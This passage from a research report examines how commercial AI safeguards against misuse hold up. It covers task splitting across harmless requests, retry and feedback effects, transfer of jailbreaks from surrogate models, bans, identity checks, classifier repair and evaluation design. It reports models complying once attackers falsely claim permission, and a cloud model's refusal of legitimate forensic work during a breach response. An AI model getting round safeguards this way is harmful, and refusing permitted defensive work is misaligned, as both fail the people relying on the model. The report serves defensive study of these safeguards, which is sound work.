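where *B* is the average number of harmless requests it may block and *D* is the number it would have to block to stop every task.

To test this, the researchers generated 500 hacking tasks that commercial models refused when asked outright. They kept a task only if a weaker model, running on the attacker's own computer, could complete it only with a stronger model's help, and if every individual request was acceptable. The 91 tasks in their experiments had at least ten harmless requests for every part. *D* for this set is 1,998, so stopping every attack would require blocking 17.5% of the 11,393 harmless requests. If the provider can block only 1% of them, about 114 requests, the formula gives an attack success rate of 94%.

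The ideal defender does much better when harmless users form recognisable groups. If the same known accounts repeatedly ask for a certain part, a request for it from a new account stands out. The defender can block the first request from each new account and allow later ones. In the most favourable arrangement, this stopped every attack while blocking only 0.8% of harmless requests. When every harmless user also arrived through a new account, the share of harmless requests blocked returned to 17.5%. In random groupings between those extremes, with 1% of harmless requests blocked, the median attack success rate was 80%.

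Retries remove most of this advantage. To stop an attacker who tries again, the defender must also block the second request, and the second requests of all the harmless users it wrongly blocked. A fixed allowance of blocked requests therefore stops fewer attacks. In the favourable arrangement, with 1% of harmless requests blocked, attack success rose from zero with one attempt to 37% with two and 92% with sixteen. This calculation counts every refusal. If the provider counts only harmless users who never get an answer, the number of retries doesn't affect the limit, so the result depends partly on how much a temporary refusal matters.

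Feedback also helps the attacker through repeated tries. Suppose a task needs three parts, and the attacker has found a wording and type of account that get each part through 20% of the time. With one try per part, the whole task has a 0.2³ = 0.8% chance of success. With ten independent tries per part, the chance is (1 − 0.8¹⁰)³, or about 71%. In the simulations, attack success rose from 47.2% to 99.4% because the attacker used the allow-or-block verdicts to find the best approach. The defender learns far less from the same verdicts, because a block doesn't show whether it stopped an attacker or a harmless user.

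Real monitors did worse than the ideal one. On the main set of test tasks, the best realistic defence that stayed within the limits of 1% for matched harmless requests and 0.5% for unrelated traffic let 97.6% of attacks succeed on the first try. In an easier test, a monitor that matched requests to a list of known parts stopped every attack when the attacker had one try, but let 99% succeed when the attacker could retry once.

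The percentages apply only to artificial hacking tasks and to patterns of harmless traffic that the researchers chose, since no public data show how real customers' accounts are related. The ideal-defender argument doesn't depend on those choices, but it holds only if harmless users ask for the same things as the attacker.

That requirement is mostly not met when an attacker keeps trying one forbidden request. Hardly any harmless customers ask for detailed instructions for making a biological weapon, so *D* in the formula would be close to zero. The result is more relevant to the milder questions that a search like BPJ uses to measure its progress, because legitimate biologists may ask similar ones.

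Retries have a more similar effect in both cases, because an attacker with unlimited accounts can keep trying. Bans should work better against a jailbreak search, which produces many flags, than against a split task, which may produce none.

### Privacy, shared accounts and mistakes

All of these measures require the provider to know more about its customers. Identity checks create a store of passports and selfies, which Anthropic leaves with a contractor, Persona, rather than storing them itself. Anthropic's staff can consult the records when needed, for example to review an appeal, and the company says it won't use them to train models.

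Storing prompts has met more resistance. Banks, hospitals and law firms often have agreements that the provider will retain nothing, and Anthropic's 30-day rule removed that option for its strongest models. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic expected the decision to be unpopular and a risk to its business, but considered it essential for detecting attacks that span many requests.

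Both companies have since designed a compromise. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can keep the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. Automated systems search the data for signs of serious misuse and send any alerts to the customer, so Anthropic's staff don't have to read the conversations. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in which OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a problem. This system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans (The Next Web, *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*), but those plans never had zero retention.

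These designs probably work well for one company's traffic. Neither announcement explains whether the systems can compare queries between customers, which they would need to do to detect a search spread over many organisations. Until Anthropic's system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable for internal work with no retention. The real-time classifiers still apply to them, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement if someone misuses it. The risk is limited because these are mostly established companies, though a thief with one of their passwords would also benefit from the lack of retention.

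Google also exempts Cloud customers with a master agreement, by default, from prompt logging for abuse monitoring on models that it doesn't class as frontier or advanced. It warns that customers may not be able to opt out for some advanced features.

When a company builds an app on OpenAI's API, thousands of users may share one account, and closing it over one person's attack would cut off all of them. OpenAI therefore encourages companies to attach a safety identifier to each request, a scrambled code that stands for one user without naming them, so that it can block only that user. Without identifiers, the whole organisation can lose access because of suspicious cybersecurity activity.

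The identifiers are optional, and they work only as well as the app's sign-up process. OpenAI tells companies to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. But it allows a code that identifies only the session for visitors who haven't logged in, so an attacker could get a new identity by starting another visit. The provider can hold the app's owner responsible for repeated violations, which gives the owner a reason to check users more carefully. Daybreak avoids the problem by forbidding members to pass their access on to customers.

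Some bans will be mistakes. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of the appeals. In the previous half-year, it overturned 1,700 out of 52,000, or about 3%. The rate may have risen because of worse decisions, more generous reviews or a different mix of cases, and the totals are not enough to tell which. The 42,000 overturned bans are only 0.4% of all bans, but the true error rate could be higher because many people who lose an account wrongly may not appeal.

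When a provider is unsure whether a user has broken its rules, a temporary limit does less damage than a permanent one. OpenAI tells users in *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* that an extra check doesn't by itself mean they have broken a rule. Its limits on suspicious cybersecurity work normally last seven days, and users can appeal sooner. Other decisions are harder to reverse. OpenAI says it currently can't unblock an individual safety identifier, and its staff can't override a failed identity check. A provider that wants to ban accounts after only a few flags needs a better way than this to correct its errors.

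Stolen accounts get around identity checks because the original owner has already passed them. Anthropic reports that some of the attempted misuse it has seen involved stolen business credentials, which are hard to detect without monitoring a customer's traffic for unusual behaviour. A large customer's normal traffic can hide an attack. Suppose a company normally sends a million harmless queries a day, 500 of which are falsely flagged, and a thief uses its account to spread the 660,000 queries over 30 days. If the classifiers flag half of the thief's queries, only about 1% of the account's traffic is flagged, well below the limit of five in 100. But daily flags rise from 500 to about 11,500, so a provider that compares each customer with its own past would still notice.

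## Covering both routes: layers, repair and testing

Bans and identity checks make a long search harder for the person running it, but once the search has produced a working attack, other people can replay it from ordinary accounts with a few queries each. An attacker can also combine the two routes by doing most of the work on a surrogate model and sending the target only the most promising attempts.

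Earlier attacks had used both combinations. Greedy Coordinate Query and STACK's transfer version did some or all of their preparation on surrogate models. Andriushchenko and colleagues tuned suffixes using GPT-4's scores, then replayed them on Claude.

Criminals also sell access to jailbroken models, so their customers don't need to know how to jailbreak one. Google describes underground services such as Xanthorox, which claim to run their own models but rely on jailbroken commercial APIs.

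### Transfer to closed models

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed recent figures on transfer in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*. They trained an "investigator", a small open model that writes prompts meant to draw a chosen text out of another model. The investigator learned from the probabilities that Llama 3.1 8B, the surrogate, gave to the chosen text. They then tried its prompts on other models, with up to 25 prompts per target and no further training.

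| Model | Harmful strings | Harmful behaviours | Behaviours, investigator trained without real users' chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (surrogate) | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, in two setups | 9.4% and 10.6% | 16% and 28% | 8% and 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.9% | 26% | 0% |

Transfer was strong within the Llama family and much weaker outside it. The results for strings are still surprising, since Hayase and colleagues wrote in 2024 that transfer alone couldn't produce an exact string. The investigator produces ordinary sentences, which other models can also follow, while a GCG suffix depends more on the particular model it came from. Some of the strings may also be easy to elicit, since Hayase and colleagues obtained 28% of a set of the same size from an older OpenAI model with their starting prompt alone.

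The last column suggests that much of the transfer may have come from jailbreaks that people wrote, more than from shared weaknesses that the investigator discovered. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues first trained the investigator on real conversations with chatbots, which may include such jailbreaks. When they used machine-written conversations instead, success on Claude fell from 26% to zero. The test had only 50 requests, but a drop from 13 successes to none is unlikely to be chance.

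Both closed models are now old, and the evidence for 2026 is less precise. In a September interview, Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Gray Swan AI discussed jailbreaks that were found on small open models and "transferred straight to frontier systems", in the words of CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*. The published summary doesn't name the study or the models. Fredrikson co-wrote the 2023 GCG paper, which fits the description, so the remark may refer to that work and isn't good evidence about current models.

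According to other sources, this kind of transfer has become harder. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI says that gibberish strings still work, but that those tuned on open models transfer less well because companies' training methods have diverged. This is consistent with the work of Zou and colleagues, who suspected in 2023 that their attacks succeeded on OpenAI's models partly because the surrogate had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. Gleave finds that many of the most effective techniques now resemble social engineering, and hardly any of them work alone.

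*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), a large automated test, supports the same conclusion. It tried four families of attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted over several rounds. A later version from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), adds Fable 5.1 and counts a success only if at least four of five judge models agree, up from two of three in the earlier version.

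Jailbreaks written in ordinary language may still work on several companies' models at once. In *From safety research prompt to cross model universal*, an independent researcher describes one and reports disclosing it to the affected companies starting in September 2025. This is one person's account, but it is consistent with the investigator results, in which most of the transfer seemed to come from human-written chats.

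### Repair after discovery

If somebody eventually finds a way past every classifier, the provider's next chance is to repair the classifier before the attack does much damage. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well this works when the provider has seen only a few examples. Their best method has four steps:

1. The provider reviews answers after sending them and finds a successful jailbreak.
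2. A language model writes variants in the same style that ask for other harmful things, with 1,000 attempts for each type of attack.
3. The provider fine-tunes its input classifier on the variants and on harmless prompts.
4. It sets the blocking threshold so that the refusal rate stays about where it was.

The test used six known types of black-box attack on three models, with Llama Guard 2 as the input classifier. Repaired with one example of each type, the classifier cut the success rate of new attacks of the same types by a factor of more than 240. It cut the success rate of altered versions of the attacks, which imitate an attacker adjusting a jailbreak after a repair, by a factor of more than 15.

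Most of the benefit came from the variants. Without them, the average success rate across both sets of attacks was about 12%, compared with 1.3% when the researchers used all 1,000 attempts. A simpler method that used text-matching rules written by a language model worked well on attacks of the same type but much less well on the altered ones. The fine-tuned classifier only slightly increased refusals of harmless prompts, but the test somewhat understates the increase to expect in practice because the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same collection.

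The altered attacks were also chosen in advance, and nobody searched for new attacks against the repaired classifier. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know the method might design attacks around it. The method also won't help much if one harmful answer is enough to cause serious damage.

Later systems try to detect new attacks automatically. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) treats a prompt unlike its training data as a possible new jailbreak. It detected 96% of such prompts and blocked every attack in the test after a median of two updates, half as many as Llama Guard needed with the same kind of training. It became somewhat worse at ordinary classification, though less so than Llama Guard. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) started with no information about attacks and raised its detection rate from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 adversarial prompts. These results also come from collections of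 known jailbreaks, so they show that the systems learn quickly, but not that they can resist an attacker who searches for new jailbreaks.

The speed of repair matters because the attacker can start again. If each search takes *s* days and each successful attack works for *d* days before a repair, an attacker who always restarts has a working attack for a share of the time equal to

d / (s + d).

At 60 queries a minute, a search the size of BPJ's on Claude takes about eight days. If the provider takes a day to find and repair each hole, the attacker has a working jailbreak about 11% of the time. If it takes 30 days, that rises to 79%. These figures may be too high because the formula assumes that repairs don't make the next search harder, or too low because it assumes that only one person is searching.

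Finding a vulnerability may take longer than repairing it. Someone who replays an effective jailbreak triggers few blocks, so the provider has to learn about it from stored conversations, its own testers or outside reports. Bounties encourage outside reports, but only from people who know where to send them. The independent researcher who disclosed the cross-company jailbreak couldn't find a way to report it to every company, and called for better reporting channels or a central body to receive reports.

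### Which defence affects which route

The table compares the main defences in four situations. A replayed string is one prepared on another model, while a shared universal jailbreak is one that someone else found on the target.

| Defence | Replayed string | Search with scores | Search with one bit | Shared universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Stops GCG text: at most 1% passed. Doesn't affect fluent text | Slows: even with gradients, only 20% of suffixes passed a windowed filter | Probably slows BPJ, whose text is jumbled; no test | Stops jumbled text, by inference. Doesn't affect fluent text: it flagged none of 3,000 records |
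| Withholding scores | Doesn't affect: suffixes tuned on GPT-4 worked on Claude | Stops it on that API, but attackers can use text instead | Doesn't affect: BPJ uses no scores | Doesn't affect: replaying needs no scores |
| Trained classifier | Stops most: success fell from 86% to 4.4% on prewritten prompts | Slows at best: searches beat four prompt-injection classifiers 71% to over 90% of the time | Slows: BPJ needed 660,000 queries on Claude | Doesn't affect until retrained: BPJ's text worked on new questions |
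| Group monitor | Doesn't affect a single query, which has no group | Probably slows; no test on language models | Stops BPJ as published (77% to 0%), but adaptive attacks reached 100% | May slow: one monitor caught many jailbreaks that testers tried across accounts |
| Bans and identity checks | Doesn't affect a string that works first time | Slows if queries trigger flags; no test | Slows: an estimated 6,600 accounts at 50 flags each | Hardly affects: few flags to count |
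| Rapid repair | Stops most of a known type: over 240-fold fall | May slow; no test | May slow, according to Anthropic's findings on BPJ; no figures | Stops most once found: over 15-fold fall for altered versions |

No single defence covers all four situations, but some make up for each other's gaps. A strong classifier lengthens the attacker's search, which gives bans and group monitors time to work. If the search succeeds anyway, only repair does much to stop other people from reusing the result, and the provider can make the repair faster if it has kept the conversations.

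Multiplying the layers' failure rates would be a mistake because it assumes that the layers fail independently. If they did, two layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1%. But an attacker who can query the whole system looks for attacks that both layers miss, and there may be many of these if the layers learned from similar data. There is also little evidence on combinations. Several cells in the table are inferred, and the figures in the others come from different models, attacks and years.

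### A test that covers both routes

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that a developer first state what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it is considering. The developer then lists three kinds of safeguard: those inside the system, those that control access, and those that keep the others effective over time. Next, it gathers evidence, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, preferably with outside review.

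Most published tests cover only part of these defences. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that current evaluations focus on safeguards around the model and leave out access controls and monitoring after release. BPJ's test, for instance, left out bans, and Anthropic's 2025 public challenge left out repair.

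A fuller test could have five parts.

| Part | What happens | Bans and repair | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Testers send stored attacks unchanged | Off | Success rates for public, surrogate-made and previously successful attacks |
| Search | Adaptive attacks with scores, text or one bit | Off | Success after 100, 10,000 and 1 million queries, and the share blocked |
| Search under enforcement | The same attacks from ordinary accounts | On | Success, accounts lost, money and days spent |
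| Reuse | Other testers replay what the search found | On | How many new requests it answers, and for how many days |
| Harmless use | Real customers' traffic | On | Queries blocked and accounts closed, by field of work |

The replay set should include attacks the developer has never trained on, because otherwise a high score may only reflect memorization. It should also keep fluent prompts separate from jumbled ones, since a filter can stop nearly all of one kind and none of the other. The three query budgets are only examples.

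Testers can measure how much bans add by running the search twice, with enforcement off to test the classifier and with enforcement on to test the whole service. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose a cheaper way to estimate the same thing. The main group of testers keeps its accounts, but the developer tells them whenever they would have been banned and adds a time penalty. The size of the penalty is based on how long a second group takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

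Tests of repair also need to account for testers who may use a jailbreak faster than real attackers would. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak could use it on every question within an hour, before a nightly update, while a real attacker may need only a few answers a day. Clymer and colleagues therefore run the update every 24 hours or after a tester has obtained a set number of answers (three in their example), whichever comes first. If testers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer can give edited copies of one jailbreak to several testers to better measure how well repair works.

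The choice of harmful requests also affects the result. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) measures "misuse uplift", how much more often an attacker completes harmful tasks with a strong, guarded model than with a weak one that never refuses. A request that the weak model can already answer adds nothing to this measure, even if the attacker easily gets it past the safeguards.

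Small tests can easily make a system look safer than it is. If an attack fails in all of *n* independent trials, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. If ten complete BPJ searches all failed, the exact limit would be 26%. A hundred failed searches would lower it to 3%, but would cost about $33,000 if each cost as much as the one on Claude.

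Measuring false positives takes even larger samples because they are so rare. At a rate of 0.05%, 5,000 harmless queries would produce two or three blocks, too few to compare two systems. A million would produce about 500, give or take 45. The queries should come from real traffic, including the awkward requests that researchers tend to remove from public collections. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure. It scores the user's request separately from the model's response, which distinguishes a harmless answer to a harmful request from a real breach. GovAI says companies should report results for each version of a service, since the same model may have different safeguards for different customers.

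### From attacker effort to risk

A test like this measures how much work an attack takes, but the developer still has to decide whether that is enough. Clymer and colleagues use that effort to estimate harm as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Their example concerns people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who would need at least two weeks to attempt something catastrophic.

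Suppose a novice makes *Q* useful requests a day and needs *r* of them. Without safeguards, this takes r/Q days. With safeguards, the novice also spends E(r) days getting around them. The model assumes that safeguards only cause delay, so

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q),

where p_pre(t) and p_post(t) are the chances of success after *t* days without and with safeguards.

In an invented example, a novice needs 300 answers and can use ten a day, so the work takes 30 days without safeguards. If getting each answer past the classifiers adds half a day, the total is 180 days, and most people would probably give up. But if the novice spends 20 days finding a universal jailbreak and can then reuse it, the total is 50 days. If someone else has already published one, the total falls to about 30 days. Sharing a jailbreak can therefore remove most of the protection at once, even though the classifier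 hasn't changed.

The harm that the assistant adds each year is then

a · D · ∫ [p_post(t) − p_none(t)] · f(t) dt.

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the average damage from a successful one, p_none(t) is the chance of success without any assistant, and f(t) describes how long people keep trying. If hardly anyone would persist for 180 days, safeguards that delay them that long prevent most of the harm.

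The calculation also shows how quickly a developer must respond. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless, but the risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit because attempts take time. A developer that kept a promise to repair the system or restrict access within one month would have acted soon enough. The three-month figure depends on invented inputs, and Clymer and colleagues call the calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They also leave open what to do about harms that take only a few days or a few requests.

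The approach covers both routes because the testers may search for their own jailbreaks or look for existing ones online and on black markets. The developer would also buy jailbreaks there if the price fell to what a novice might pay. A novice may be able to afford one. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but that is less than half of the novice's budget in the example.

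The model fits automated attacks less well because it is based on the attacker's time, and a program can search for weeks while its owner does something else. A developer would also have to count money and accounts. Otherwise, weeks of unattended searching would be counted as weeks of tedious work.

### What attackers are known to do

Many attackers don't need any of these methods. In August 2026, Cisco's threat intelligence group, Talos, published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an analysis of prompt logs from real attackers. The logs came from computers running coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex, and the attackers had exposed them online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

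The analysts found that attackers usually just claimed to own the systems or to have permission to test them, and the model complied. Others split the work across several sessions or described it in neutral terms. The analysts found no sophisticated encoding or other advanced tricks. When one person's model refused, they switched to an uncensored model that did the job. Another person was building a tool to flood websites with traffic and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model started to resist only after it had written the basic tool.

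Some of the operations caused real damage. A French-speaking operator, whom Cisco Talos rated an intermediate programmer at best, used AI to turn public research on a known flaw into an automated system for stealing passwords and keys. Its target list had 9,180 computers, and the files it collected appear to come from 54 of them. Refusals were sometimes an obstacle, and several models required proof of authorisation from people who seemed to be beginners.

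The sample is probably biased towards careless attackers, since careful ones don't leave their logs online. An attacker who queries an API with their own software might not leave this kind of log. The analysis also doesn't give the share of requests the models refused. It shows that simple methods often work for cybercrime, but it can't show that advanced ones are rare.

For this kind of misuse, a classifier that could withstand a million queries would help very little if users could get past it just by claiming to have permission. Checking that claim, as the vetted access programmes do, seems more useful, though Axios reports that some of the attackers were apparently using stolen business accounts. By contrast, a provider can block requests for detailed instructions for biological weapons whatever the user claims, so attackers seeking them have more reason to search for a way past the classifier.

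Stricter refusals in cybersecurity also hurt defenders. When the AI company Hugging Face was responding to a breach in July 2026, its main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data, which delayed the response, according to Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence*. Attackers can avoid such refusals by using open models. Oathout and colleagues found that the leading open model gave harmful answers to 44% of 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse. Every closed model did so for less than 16% of the prompts, and the best two for less than 1%.

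AISI found that GLM-5.2, the most capable open model it tested, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. The gap was six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Even a perfect safeguard on an API would therefore keep a given level of hacking ability from attackers for only about half a year, unless the gap widens again.
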